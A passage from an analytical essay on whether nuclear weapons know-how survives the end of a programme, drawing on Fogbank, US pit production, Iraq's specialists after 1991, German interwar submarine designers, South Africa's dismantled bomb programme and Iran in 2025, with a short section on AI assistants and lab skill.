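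The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, read the audit as evidence that bad planning did at least as much damage as the shortage of trained staff. In a reply the Center published, NNSA said that such troubles are normal when a complex new production line starts, that retirements had made them worse, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. NNSA had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, and the Center was arguing against senators who used Fogbank to justify new warheads and facilities. But GAO's account of the late plant and the unused pilot line supports the Center's reading. Having the veterans back might have saved NNSA up to a year, but probably less.

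NNSA had a similar problem with the B61 bomb in the same years. It planned to reuse a critical material, decided after tests that it could not, and spent an extra $11 million trying to develop an alternative, which it then could not produce. It got around the problem because officials changed some requirements and cut the number of bombs to be refurbished, and because retired bombs supplied enough of the original material. A government that wants to rebuild quickly could find a hidden store of old components more useful than people who know how to make new ones.

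### Making plutonium pits again

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Most American pits came from the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which stopped making them in 1989, and for decades afterwards Los Alamos made only small numbers. The government now wants regular production again. In 2023 TIME reported that it had spent about $5 billion overhauling cramped, ageing facilities. Los Alamos's budget that year was $4.6 billion, 130 per cent more than five years earlier, and the laboratory had a record 17,273 staff and was recruiting more across the country. In October 2024 NNSA announced that Los Alamos had made the first stockpile-standard pit for a new warhead, the W87-1.

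Rocky Flats left much better records than the Fogbank plant did. Its teams documented every process in detail, and the head of the laboratory's data division writes in Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), an issue of its magazine devoted to knowledge, that those papers still help with decisions. Even so, restarting production took a great deal of money and time. Most of the visible spending went on buildings, furnaces and lathes, so the total doesn't show how much the loss of skill cost. The case does show that a country with money, good files, a working laboratory and no need to hide its work can still take many years to resume making something it once made by the thousand.

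Experiments can be slow to resume too. In September 2025, one Los Alamos facility took moving images of plutonium under explosive shock for the first time since 2007. The scientist Anna Llobet had been working towards the experiment since 2016. She describes it as highly complex and dependent on people from many disciplines, so here too missing skill explains at most part of the delay.

### Skills that faded and skills that replaced them

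The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its designers soon began to warn that their skills would be lost. Los Alamos scientists told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that in 10 or 20 years the country would be unable to maintain its arsenal or restart production without a new archive of their know-how. Both weapons design laboratories were then writing down everything they could.

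An anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos found staff who joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. One engineer worried that younger colleagues couldn't carry out a nuclear test if asked. But in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), published nearly fifteen years after the last test, the anthropologist judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons.

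Sims helps to explain why. He found that stockpile surveillance, the regular inspection of stored warheads for signs of ageing, created new skills while old ones faded. A young engineer who has never seen a nuclear explosion may have examined more aged components than her predecessors, who replaced weapons before they grew old. Gusterson adds that designers' training became longer and more formal, and that the laboratories codified more of what they taught. The uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi described requires that there be no new generation to teach, but the American laboratories kept hiring.

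Buffett, an Air Force officer writing at the Air War College, was more pessimistic in 2013. She thought that neither the working environment at Livermore nor its way of storing data did enough to pass on tacit knowledge before the last people with testing experience retired. Her view is hard to disprove because the new designers' confidence rests on simulations and partial experiments, and without a nuclear test nobody can compare their judgement directly with the veterans'.

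Some experts whom Christopher Ford interviewed for a 2010 Hudson Institute paper thought that quickly and reliably rebuilding today's American designs, with staff who had never built or tested them, "might scarcely be possible at all", according to a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus. They were talking about reproducing particular warheads, which have to be small, reliable and an exact fit for a missile, whereas the three beginners who designed a bomb at Livermore in three person-years could design whatever they liked. A government that insists on its old weapon needs far more of the lost know-how than one that will accept a cruder bomb, so a dismantled programme might be unable to reproduce its old weapons and still be able to produce something dangerous.

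### How quickly a cadre shrinks

Suppose a government closes a programme that employed 1,000 specialists and trains nobody new. If a fixed share *r* of those who remain retires, dies, emigrates or leaves the trade for good each year, the number left after *t* years is 1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5 per cent a year, about 540 remain after 12 years, which is roughly how long Iraq's nuclear staff went without a weapons programme before the 2003 invasion. At 10 per cent, about 280 remain. The number halves in thirteen and a half years at the lower rate and in about six and a half at the higher one.

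These figures are invented, and the calculation is too crude to measure what a government could rebuild. It counts a metallurgist who last worked with uranium twelve years ago the same as one who stopped yesterday. Some of the 540 will have forgotten much of what made them useful, or will know only obsolete equipment.

Training can offset these losses. At a 5 per cent annual loss, fifty good recruits a year would keep the number at 1,000. A government can provide such training openly if it has a civilian industry that uses similar skills, but young people have to want the jobs. Buffett describes how Germany struggled with a sharp fall in the number of nuclear science students after it decided to phase out nuclear power, while it still needed experts to run and regulate the remaining reactors safely.

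The headcount also doesn't show how many teams have been lost. Suppose the 1,000 specialists worked in 200 teams of five, and that people leave independently of one another. At a 5 per cent yearly loss, each person has a 54 per cent chance of still being available after 12 years, but the chance that a whole team is available is 0.54 to the fifth power, or less than 5 per cent. About nine of the 200 teams would be complete. At a 10 per cent yearly loss, there would probably be none. This exaggerates the damage, because most teams can cope with one new member, and colleagues who move together to a civilian employer may stay together for decades. Still, an inspector with a list of 540 available specialists could badly misjudge how much of the old organisation survives.

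### Could an AI assistant replace the veteran?

Los Alamos now has a chatbot, called Terrier, that searches more than two million documents on its classified network. The documents go back to the Manhattan Project and include material from Rocky Flats. The laboratory calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index its eight decades of papers, but software has made them usable. Terrier answers questions with results from those documents rather than a general answer of its own. One of its developers says most of the people who created the information are no longer there.

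A tool like this makes explicit knowledge much easier to find, and some of what seems to be lost skill is actually written down in files that people can't find. It might have helped with Fogbank if somebody had recorded the old cleaning method and an engineer had thought to compare it with the new one. Los Alamos National Laboratory does not claim that the tool replaces experience. The same issue of the magazine stresses mentoring and deliberately passing on tacit knowledge that manuals and databases do not contain.

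General-purpose AI models might do more, by suggesting what to try when a procedure fails. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. Novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, either with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of the others, so the models evidently did not make beginners competent at laboratory work.

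AI may still make a difference. Only about one novice in seventeen finished, and with so few successes a trial of ordinary size can easily miss a modest benefit. The models tested are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A government that wanted to rebuild a weapons programme would give the assistant not to novices but to trained engineers, who can describe a failure accurately and recognise a sensible suggestion.

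An AI assistant can use only what somebody types, photographs or measures, and better models will not remove that limit by themselves. The physicists who could not get their lasers to work in the 1970s did not know that the length of a wire was worth mentioning. A visitor who had seen a working laser would have noticed it just by looking. A more useful trial for this question would give experienced engineers a difficult but harmless manufacturing job, provide half of them with an AI assistant and let the other half telephone a veteran, and see who finished first.

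## Iraq after 1991: the specialists were kept and the programme was not rebuilt

Livermore's experiment and the Fogbank delay suggest how people manage without veterans. Iraq, by contrast, still had most of its specialists after bombing and inspectors destroyed its nuclear weapons plants in 1991 and 1992. For the next decade, the government tried to keep these specialists.

After the invasion of 2003, an American-led search team called the Iraq Survey Group questioned these people, read captured papers and visited the places where they had worked. Senator Carl Levin told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2004 that the team had some 1,750 people and had visited 1,200 suspect sites (recorded in the committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). The fullest account of what happened to the specialists is the group's *Nuclear*,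 a chapter of the report that its head, Charles Duelfer, delivered in September 2004.

### What the programme had reached by 1991

In early 1991 the programme employed several thousand people. Its main route to bomb material was electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones, which are needed for a bomb, land apart from the heavier ones. Engineers were still commissioning the machines and had enriched only micrograms of uranium. A separate team had one centrifuge running on a test stand and was preparing a small cascade, a set of linked machines. That team had progressed slowly until August 1988, when German engineers brought European design data to Baghdad and the Iraqis immediately copied it. According to the Iraq Survey Group, other specialists were working on a first weapon design, which they hoped to develop into one that a missile could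 carry.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered a crash effort to make one bomb from the fuel of its research reactors. The effort failed because the staff had not mastered the enrichment cascade, the recovery of uranium from the fuel or the weapon itself. Iraq's specialists knew a good deal about building machines to enrich uranium, but none of them had run a full enrichment plant or made a bomb core.

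### Whole teams moved into state companies

Most of these people worked for an organisation with the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3. Its Group 2 handled electromagnetic separation and chemistry, Group 3 provided administrative support, and Group 4 worked on the weapon. The centrifuge engineers had started as Group 1 and split off in 1987.

At first Iraq tried to hide the whole programme. At the end of May 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered staff to collect all documents and equipment that revealed treaty violations, and the army took the equipment away. Managers told researchers to empty their laboratories before the inspectors came, and some researchers rebuilt theirs at Baghdad University. A primary school received equipment from Al Athir, the planned weapons plant. One university turned down a laboratory because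 it feared inspectors would find it. The concealment soon failed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seized separation components that summer and weapons documents in September, and Iraq admitted to more of the programme each time.

The government dissolved PC-3 in March 1992. Hussein Kamil distributed its staff among the companies of the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the state arms industry. A senior scientist at the commission told the Iraq Survey Group that the staff often moved as whole groups. By 1998 the chemists were together at a company called Ibn Sina, the materials scientists at Al Raya, the uranium metallurgists at Al Zahf al Kabeer and the centrifuge engineers at Al Majd. Al Tahadi employed the electromagnetic separation specialists and part of the old weapons group.

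If much tacit knowledge belongs to teams, as Collins and Sims suggest, this was a good way to preserve it. Some of the new work also resembled the old. The chemists at Ibn Sina purified phosphoric acid and separated rare-earth metals, using processes similar to those for extracting uranium.

Other jobs had little to do with nuclear work. Many of the specialists helped rebuild the country's infrastructure after the war. The Iraq Survey Group listed the late-1990s posts of twenty senior scientists, nine of whom were directors-general of state companies or centres. One of the nine, a former centrifuge engineer, ran a firm that made copper and brass products. Promotion gave such people a reason to stay in Iraq, but running that firm gave the engineer no practice in building centrifuges.

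### Pay rises and a ban on leaving

The government did not look after its specialists consistently. *Case Study* (2005), a presidential commission's study of the American intelligence failure over Iraq, reports that sanctions had badly damaged the economy and that many scientists left for better prospects abroad. In 1997 Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the new head of the arms industry, abolished the extra pay that former PC-3 staff had received. He appeared to feel no loyalty to the old nuclear programme.

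Saddam had been president of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the country's civilian nuclear body, in the 1970s. In 1999 many scientists were leaving it because conditions were so poor. A former employee told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam then raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. In 2000 he began asking Huwaysh about the welfare of the former PC-3 scientists in the arms industry, whom he called "my people". Some of the money came from the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which he had accepted in late 1996 and which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods.

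The arms industry also sponsored more university research, going from about 40 projects in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002. Huwaysh said he had started the scheme because universities were losing professors to better-paid jobs in industry. It helped experienced scientists pass on what they knew. Many researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission also taught or supervised students, so a list of former PC-3 staff would have missed some of the people learning from them.

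In 2001 or 2002 Saddam ordered Fadil al-Janabi, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, to keep nuclear scientists together there. The Iraq Survey Group quotes the order at the front of its chapter but ends the quotation at "available when needed". The fuller version, as Huwaysh remembered it, continues "for starting numerous new projects", though he did not know what these were. The cut makes the order look a little more sinister. Around March 2001 al-Janabi had also asked Saddam to bring the former staff back to Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre. Saddam told him not to ask for them yet, because the arms industry needed them for other programmes. He would probably have agreed if he had been in a hurry to build a bomb.

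### A bomb designer's rail gun

In early 1999 Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led the weapons group of PC-3, started work at the Atomic Energy Commission on a new project that would have alarmed almost any inspector. It was a rail gun, an experimental device that uses a very large electric current to drive a projectile along metal rails. His deputy came from the electromagnetic separation programme, and several other former colleagues reviewed designs or supplied parts.

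Participants told the Iraq Survey Group that the gun was meant to shoot down aircraft. American and British planes were patrolling no-fly zones over Iraq, and one scientist said Saddam had become obsessed with bringing one down. Sa'id's papers connected the project to air defence, and the air defence commander visited it. But Sa'id also set up laboratories for flash X-rays, high-speed photography and impact studies, which with further development could have helped design a nuclear weapon. He bought some of the equipment privately through a trusted colleague from PC-3, and the director of the company that built the X-ray machine reportedly knew nothing about the job. One source compared working on the project to attending a seminar. Investigators also found a proposal to recruit and train university students over ten years.

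The gun was weak. At best it fired a 28-gram plastic projectile at 885 metres a second, roughly the speed of a rifle bullet, and only 1 to 3 per cent of the electrical energy went into the projectile. Amir al-Sa'di, Saddam's former scientific adviser, called the idea of using it against aircraft ridiculous and suspected that somebody had invented the project to get funding. Another scientist thought that Sa'id, who was close to retirement, wanted to impress Saddam.

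The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the gun was for air defence, although the work kept up skills that a weapons programme could use. It noted that Sa'id had applied for another job, probably in late 2002, and doubted that he would have needed one if he had been part of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. The Group could not ask him because he had died on 8 April 2003, reportedly while trying to drive through a Coalition roadblock.

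### The blueprints at home

In mid-2003 Mahdi al-Ubaydi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, gave Coalition forces a set of centrifuge components and complete, workable blueprints. He had hidden them at his home in 1991 so that Iraq could restart the programme once sanctions ended. Hussein Kamil reportedly approved this later in 1991, and Saddam's son Qusay confirmed the order in 1992, but after that nobody contacted al-Ubaydi about the components or blueprints.

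It is unclear how far this was government policy. Al-Sa'di said any scientist who kept nuclear material at home was acting on his own, and a former weapons designer doubted there had been any orders. The Iraq Survey Group could not show that the government still knew about the cache or planned to use it. A second scientist had kept reports, foreign patents, special materials and part of a machine from the electromagnetic programme near his home. Nobody had specifically told him to, but he believed his supervisors knew.

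In October 1997 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had a technically coherent picture of the old programme, but the missing centrifuge documents troubled the agency. Iraq had handed over a large collection of papers after Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, but not the full set that the German engineers had supplied.

The blueprints had little to do with tacit skill. They were explicit knowledge, so other engineers could have used them without al-Ubaydi, though less easily. They are still a good reason to question people, because the most obvious person to ask had the papers that inspectors lacked in his home. However, al-Ubaydi gave them up only after the government had fallen, and what he would have said in a 1998 interview is unknown.

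### The staff remained and the ability decayed

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it steadily decayed. It found no resumed work on enrichment or weapon design. In 2002, veterans of an abandoned attempt to enrich uranium with lasers demonstrated a new laser of a kind that might have helped with enrichment, but the scientist in charge said that Huwaysh had expressly forbidden such work.

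Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who had good reason to deny everything, and looters had stripped many sites. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) reports that the investigators were in most ways less able to gather information than the UN inspectors before them. Some documents from before the war are more convincing because they were not written for American investigators. In May 2001, for instance, the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi reported to Baghdad that it had turned down a Ugandan businessman who offered to sell it uranium.

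A full restart would also have been hard to hide. The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuge manufacturing, build thousands of machines, learn to operate them and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them. The veterans could have helped with the manufacturing, but they would have been less help in operating a plant, because they had never run one, and their experience could not have replaced the uranium gas.

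The finding that skills decayed is less certain than the finding that the programme stopped. Nobody asked the old centrifuge team to build a centrifuge, so the investigators had to judge from interviews and the condition of the laboratories. Al-Sa'di told them that Iraqi science had declined under sanctions, and that younger scientists could not tell the difference between proving an idea and mass-producing a working system. By 2001 some machines in the workshop at Tuwaitha no longer worked properly, and former employees who chose or installed the replacements described them as cheap Taiwanese models that were prone to break. The specialists had probably lost some of their skill, but they had also lost most of the equipment they needed to use it, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

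### What Kay suspected and what Duelfer found

David Kay, who had led UN nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991, ran the Iraq Survey Group before Duelfer. After three months of work, he told Congress in *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* (Kay, 2003) that some of the programme's key technical groups had "remained largely intact" and were doing dual-use work in the arms industry. Some of the scientists believed the government had preserved these groups to rebuild the weapons programme, but none could produce an order or a plan. Kay thought the growth of the Atomic Energy Commission since 1999 might have been early preparation for weapons research. He also reported signs of interest in centrifuges from 2002, mainly because Sa'id's activities had made some of his former colleagues suspicious.

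A year later, Duelfer's team had not found evidence to support these suspicions. For example, Kay had cited a senior official who believed that by 2000 Saddam had lost patience with sanctions and wanted to restart the programme. The official was evidently Huwaysh, and the Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that he could offer no concrete evidence for his belief.

Kay stressed that groups of specialists remained intact, while Duelfer stressed that their ability decayed. Both accounts can be true, because a team can keep its members for ten years and still forget how to do work it no longer does.

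The Iraq Survey Group also found no clear indication of why the government had moved people as it did. One scientist from the old programme said that Hussein Kamil wanted to keep researchers together for a future weapons programme. Several senior officials described a plan to sustain skills, while Huwaysh said that people went where their skills fitted. The group thought the transfers were consistent with saving knowledge for a future bomb, but also with using scarce engineers where the country most needed them. Whatever the intent, some of the work preserved skills that a weapons programme would need. An inspector who sees that a cadre still exists therefore can't infer that its government is keeping it for a weapon.

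The evidence about what Saddam wanted in the long run is better. Senior Iraqis, several from his inner circle, told the Iraq Survey Group they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. But Huwaysh quoted Saddam as saying that Iraq did not intend to return to its old programmes if the Security Council met its obligations. I give more weight to the assumption of Saddam's associates than to that conditional promise because they knew him well, but it was still an assumption about something he had not yet done.

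In October 2004 President Bush said Duelfer's report proved that Saddam still had the know-how, materials and means to make weapons of mass destruction, and still intended to make them. He was wrong about the means for nuclear weapons, since Iraq had no working enrichment programme, and he ignored that the knowledge was decaying. As Arms Control Today pointed out, Duelfer had testified that sanctions were eroding both Iraq's ability to produce nuclear weapons and its ability to retain the staff.

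Kay was more worried about Iraqi expertise spreading abroad than about a secret restart inside Iraq. He warned Congress that Iraqi specialists and technical information could speed up weapons programmes in other countries, a worry that was also behind later job programmes for Iraqi scientists. In March 2004 he told Arms Control Today that continued UN monitoring would have detected a restart. Such monitoring can find a new enrichment plant in Iraq, but it does nothing about an engineer who has emigrated.

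### How American analysts misread the cadre

In October 2002, five months before the invasion, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. (The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets.) They also cited Iraq's efforts to "re-establish and enhance its cadre of weapons personnel".

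The cadre mattered more to the Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear specialists. They correctly thought the tubes were probably for rockets, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. *Case Study* says they based this on the cadre, attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion. It accepted that Iraq might be making a limited effort to maintain nuclear capabilities, but saw no compelling case that it was pursuing a comprehensive programme.

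The agencies' reports about people were at least partly right. They said that scientists were returning to the Atomic Energy Commission and that Iraq had "reassembled" many of the old staff. Saddam did take more interest in these people after 1999, and many had been working together since 1992. The mistake was to treat this as a sign that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. As late as December 2000, the same agencies had judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding it. If Iraq had kept its teams together for years without a weapons programme, finding them together in 2002 was weak evidence that it had one.

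Keeping the specialists together is weak evidence that Iraq has restarted its weapons programme. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a restart. A government that has restarted will certainly keep its specialists together, but one that hasn't may still do so, say 80 per cent of the time, because it needs them for other work. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, learning that the specialists are together raises the chance of a restart only to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35 per cent.

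A more distinctive observation would be stronger evidence. An example would be uranium metallurgists, centrifuge engineers and weapon designers all suddenly leaving their jobs for the same closed site. If that happens in half of restarts and one time in ten otherwise, seeing it would raise the chance of a restart from 30 per cent to about 68 per cent.

The Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar criticism. According to Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the committee accepted that Iraq had kept its nuclear staff trained and in jobs that could preserve their skills, but found that the intelligence did not show a "recent increase in activity".

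That criticism fairly describes the evidence the analysts had, but more information might not have prevented their mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission's budget, salaries and contact with Saddam did increase from about 1999, and it started to buy new machine tools. Huwaysh, the head of Iraq's arms industry, knew about all of this and suspected a restart, for reasons much like the Americans'. Al-Janabi and Sa'id, who were behind the purchase, both came from the old weapons programme, and he knew that making centrifuges takes precise machines. Yet Iraq had declared the tools to the UN, and commission staff told the Iraq Survey Group that they were ordinary workshop equipment. If Huwaysh could misread the signs, an outside inspector with a list of names could easily do the same.

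Dispersing the specialists also made suspicious coincidences likely, because former nuclear staff worked in so many Iraqi arms companies that a sensitive purchase for almost any military purpose could end up near some of them. One report placed a planned magnet factory at Al Tahadi, and some reports noted that people there had worked in the nuclear programme. But according to *Case Study*, the sources on the purchase thought the magnets were probably for missiles.

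Analysts were also afraid of being fooled again, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The commission found that they came to demand proof that Iraq had no banned weapons, and treated signs that it had none as further evidence of concealment. It is easy to reason this way about a surviving cadre of specialists, since no government can prove that it will never use its engineers for a weapon.

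Inspectors who visited buildings came much closer to the truth than the American estimate did. They returned to Iraq in November 2002. Less than four months later, about two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. According to Kerr, they had also found no signs of nuclear work in the new or rebuilt buildings that had aroused suspicion.

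### What follows for the argument about people

Of the four links in the argument, Iraq best supports the claim that know-how stays with the specialists, though only partly. Many specialists stayed in the country, often beside their old colleagues, long after the plants had gone. But the Iraq Survey Group reported that their ability declined when they stopped doing the work, so anyone who counted the remaining specialists in 2002 would have overestimated what they could still do.

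The Iraqi case does little to show whether the essential know-how was tacit. The centrifuge programme sped up after German engineers arrived, but they brought documents as well as experience, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The programme's head also thought the blueprints were worth hiding for years.

Iraq did not try to rebuild its programme, so whether veterans would have made rebuilding much faster remains untested. In 1997 American agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, assuming some foreign help, according to *Case Study*. Nobody can check that estimate, and it doesn't show how much longer newcomers would have taken. Still, Iraq counts against the strong version of the argument, which holds that a state that keeps its specialists has lost little. By 2002 Iraq had kept many of them for over a decade and was further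 from a bomb than in 1991. Saddam may have been waiting for sanctions to end, and the specialists might have proved their worth afterwards, but Iraq would still have needed years to replace the plants.

The false alarm of 2002 is a good reason not to infer a weapons programme from where specialists work. Interviews, which UN resolutions had also provided for before the war, produced much better information in 2003, but by then the government that people feared was gone. Iraq does offer some evidence that inspection can deter specialists even when they have been kept together. The arms industry's staff at Al Tahadi routinely hid an earlier rail gun project from inspectors, even though the gun's speed was well below the threshold for UN controls. According to the Iraq Survey Group, officials ended the project in 1995 because one of them was afraid that inspectors would find it.

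## Three further tests: German submarines, South Africa and Iran

Iraq kept its specialists for more than a decade but never tried to rebuild with them, so nobody knows how much time they would have saved. Germany lost the right to own submarines in 1919 but kept its designers at work abroad and had new boats in 1935. South Africa dismantled its bombs while most of the people who had made them were still young. Iran lost many of its senior specialists in the same attacks that wrecked its plants.

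### A submarine design office in The Hague

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or own submarines. In 1922 three German shipyards set up a company in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding"). According to *The Inter-War Years*, an online history of the U-boats, the German naval command meant to keep up with the technology by building and testing submarines in other countries.

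The office started with experienced staff. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that its engineers worked under Hans Techel, who had run Krupp's submarine design team since 1907. According to War History Online, Krupp eventually sent forty German engineers to the Netherlands so that a future fleet would have both finished plans and experienced people. Both are popular accounts, and the figure of forty may be rough.

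In 1925 the German navy put money into the office, and Turkey ordered two boats. Yards in Finland and Spain later built boats to German designs. Finland's *Vesikko*, launched in 1933, was the prototype for the first class that Germany built for itself. On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have up to 45 per cent of Britain's submarine tonnage, with an option to match it. *Kriegsmarine Part I* mentions a first German plan for 36 boats, nearly all small. The first, U-1, entered service eleven days after the agreement.

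### What the quick start owed to the designers

A submarine takes much longer than eleven days to build. Workers in Kiel had started on U-1 that February, and by most accounts the navy had begun storing parts for the first boats the year before. The eleven days therefore show how early Germany had started to break the treaty, but they are weak evidence of its designers' skill.

The navy's own histories stress money and organisation. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret volume for the naval high command, describes a special budget that ran alongside the public one and grew greatly after Hitler took power. According to Schuessler, rearmament was well under way by 1935 and the navy only had to stop hiding it. The Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces the contents list of another naval history, which calls the activities of Captain Lohmann, an administrator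 who ran secret funds, "a foundation for the rapid reconstruction work from 1935". Naval officers had reason to flatter the navy, but no obvious reason to favour its paymasters over its engineers.

Germany also still had its shipyards, which had kept building merchant ships and surface warships, and much of that work uses the same trades as building submarines. Designers could also learn from old submarines. According to Weapons and Warfare, French designers learned a great deal for their first ocean-going class by studying Germany's big wartime submarines, whereas Japan had German engineers closely involved in its early designs. France and Japan could both already build submarines.

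Still, Techel's engineers at the Dutch office went on designing submarines, saw yards build them and learned from the trials, whereas Iraq's centrifuge engineers kept their jobs but stopped building centrifuges. Foreign customers paid for much of the Dutch office's work. Its engineers could also train successors, which mattered because nearly seventeen years passed between the end of the war and U-1. If 5 per cent of a group leaves each year and nobody joins, almost 60 per cent will have left after seventeen years.

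Without the office, Germany would surely still have built submarines after 1935. But it would have started from the drawings of 1918, and would probably have made the mistakes in its own first boats that it instead made in boats for foreign buyers. Any estimate of the delay in months would be a guess.

This is a more favourable case for personnel verification than Iraq. An inspector who traced Krupp's submarine designers would have found some of them designing submarines in The Hague. But the Allied control commission in Germany had stopped work by the end of January 1927, according to a document in the Nuremberg transcript published by the French history site PHDN, and a company in the neutral Netherlands was beyond its reach. The boats were also not very secret, since foreign navies were buying them. Finding the designers would have helped only if the Allies had been willing to act, and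 in 1935 Britain chose to legalise the German fleet.

### South Africa's bomb makers after the bombs

South Africa had completed six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990, the date given in NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. By September 1991 staff had removed the enriched uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993, and by that August IAEA inspectors had confirmed that it no longer existed.

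*Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (Buys, 2007) gives the fullest account of the staff of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Buys, who had worked at the weapons plant, estimates that about 400 people took a direct part over the programme's lifetime, and that it employed around 230 when it stopped in 1989. On average, they joined just before turning 30 and left at 37.

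South Africa's programme began in 1971 as research on explosives for mining and construction, and had a device ready for an underground test by 1979. At first the designers trusted their calculations so little that they thought they would need a test explosion, but experiments with small reactors persuaded them that they could do without one. Like Livermore's three beginners, they chose what to build and settled on a simpler design, but they also had to make the device, which the beginners did not.

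Buys sent questionnaires to former staff in 2004 and got usable answers from 118. The respondents were self-selected, and he puts the margin of error at up to 13 percentage points. Only one person on his mailing list had an address abroad, so the survey includes almost no emigrants, the group that would interest a nonproliferation official most.

The government did not treat these people as a national asset to preserve or as a danger that needed much watching. It kept most of them on to dismantle the weapons, then tried to convert the plant to civilian and conventional military work. The conversion failed, and the plant closed in 1993. Of the respondents, 38 per cent had lost their jobs in the layoffs, 31 per cent had transferred within the state nuclear and arms groups, and 27 per cent had resigned. Severance pay was one week's wages per year of service, later raised to two, so an average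 employee left with seven to fourteen weeks' pay. Those who became unemployed were without work for a median of six months.

Two-thirds said someone had debriefed them about secrecy, but they remembered different rules. Some thought everything was still top secret, while others thought only the technical details were. One wrote, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested".

In March 1994 sixteen former employees threatened to sell what they knew to the highest bidder unless they received better severance terms, worth over $1 million in all. Armscor, the state arms company, threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws, and they dropped the threat. Some of them later told Buys that they had been bluffing.

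Buys rated the risk from former staff as moderate to high, and was surprised to find no evidence that any of them had helped another country to get a bomb. He did find a South African, Johan Meyer, in Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. Meyer had resigned from the state uranium enrichment company in 1980 and become a subcontractor, supplying it with pipework. He had never worked in the weapons teams, so an inspector with a list of team members would not have been watching him.

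Only about a quarter of the respondents thought they had acquired skills so specific to the programme that those skills became obsolete when it ended. This might mean that most of the work needed ordinary engineering skill, which would fit the fact that the largest professional groups were mechanical and electrical engineers. But people are poor judges of their own tacit knowledge, for the reason Polanyi gave, so some respondents may have been unaware of what they knew.

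### A capability the government did not want

In the early 1990s South Africa was much closer to a bomb than Iraq ever was. It had the uranium and people who had built several bombs, but its government did not want nuclear weapons. De Klerk halted the programme as soon as he took office in September 1989, while he was opening the way to majority rule. In 1993 he told parliament that the Cuban withdrawal from Angola and the end of the Cold War had removed the need for a deterrent.

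The uranium went under IAEA safeguards after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so a later government could not easily have used it without inspectors noticing. That leaves some doubt about how much of the restraint was due to choice rather than fear of discovery. Cirincione (2004) described South Africa as the first country to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily, but thought that questions about its weapons complex and enrichment work would remain until the country was completely transparent.

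Of the staff asked how they felt about the end of the programme, 66 per cent felt a sense of loss and 51 per cent were glad it had ended; they could give more than one answer. About 14 per cent thought South Africa should have remained a nuclear power. Any government that changed its mind after 1994 would have had to win back specialists its predecessor had laid off, many of whom were bitter about their treatment. A survey of their skills would not show how many would have come back.

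South Africa is therefore good evidence that a country can keep its experts and material without rebuilding, but it provides no evidence that the experts would have been slow to rebuild if asked.

### Who died in Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants and killing its nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. Iran says its programme was peaceful, and American intelligence agencies had assessed that it was not building a bomb. Israel said the scientists it killed had been working on a bomb.

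The published totals differ because they count different people. According to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers. The day after he spoke, Iranian state television announced the death of another scientist, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, whose 17-year-old son had died in an earlier strike. The Israeli military published a list of 11 names, including Seddighi Saber.

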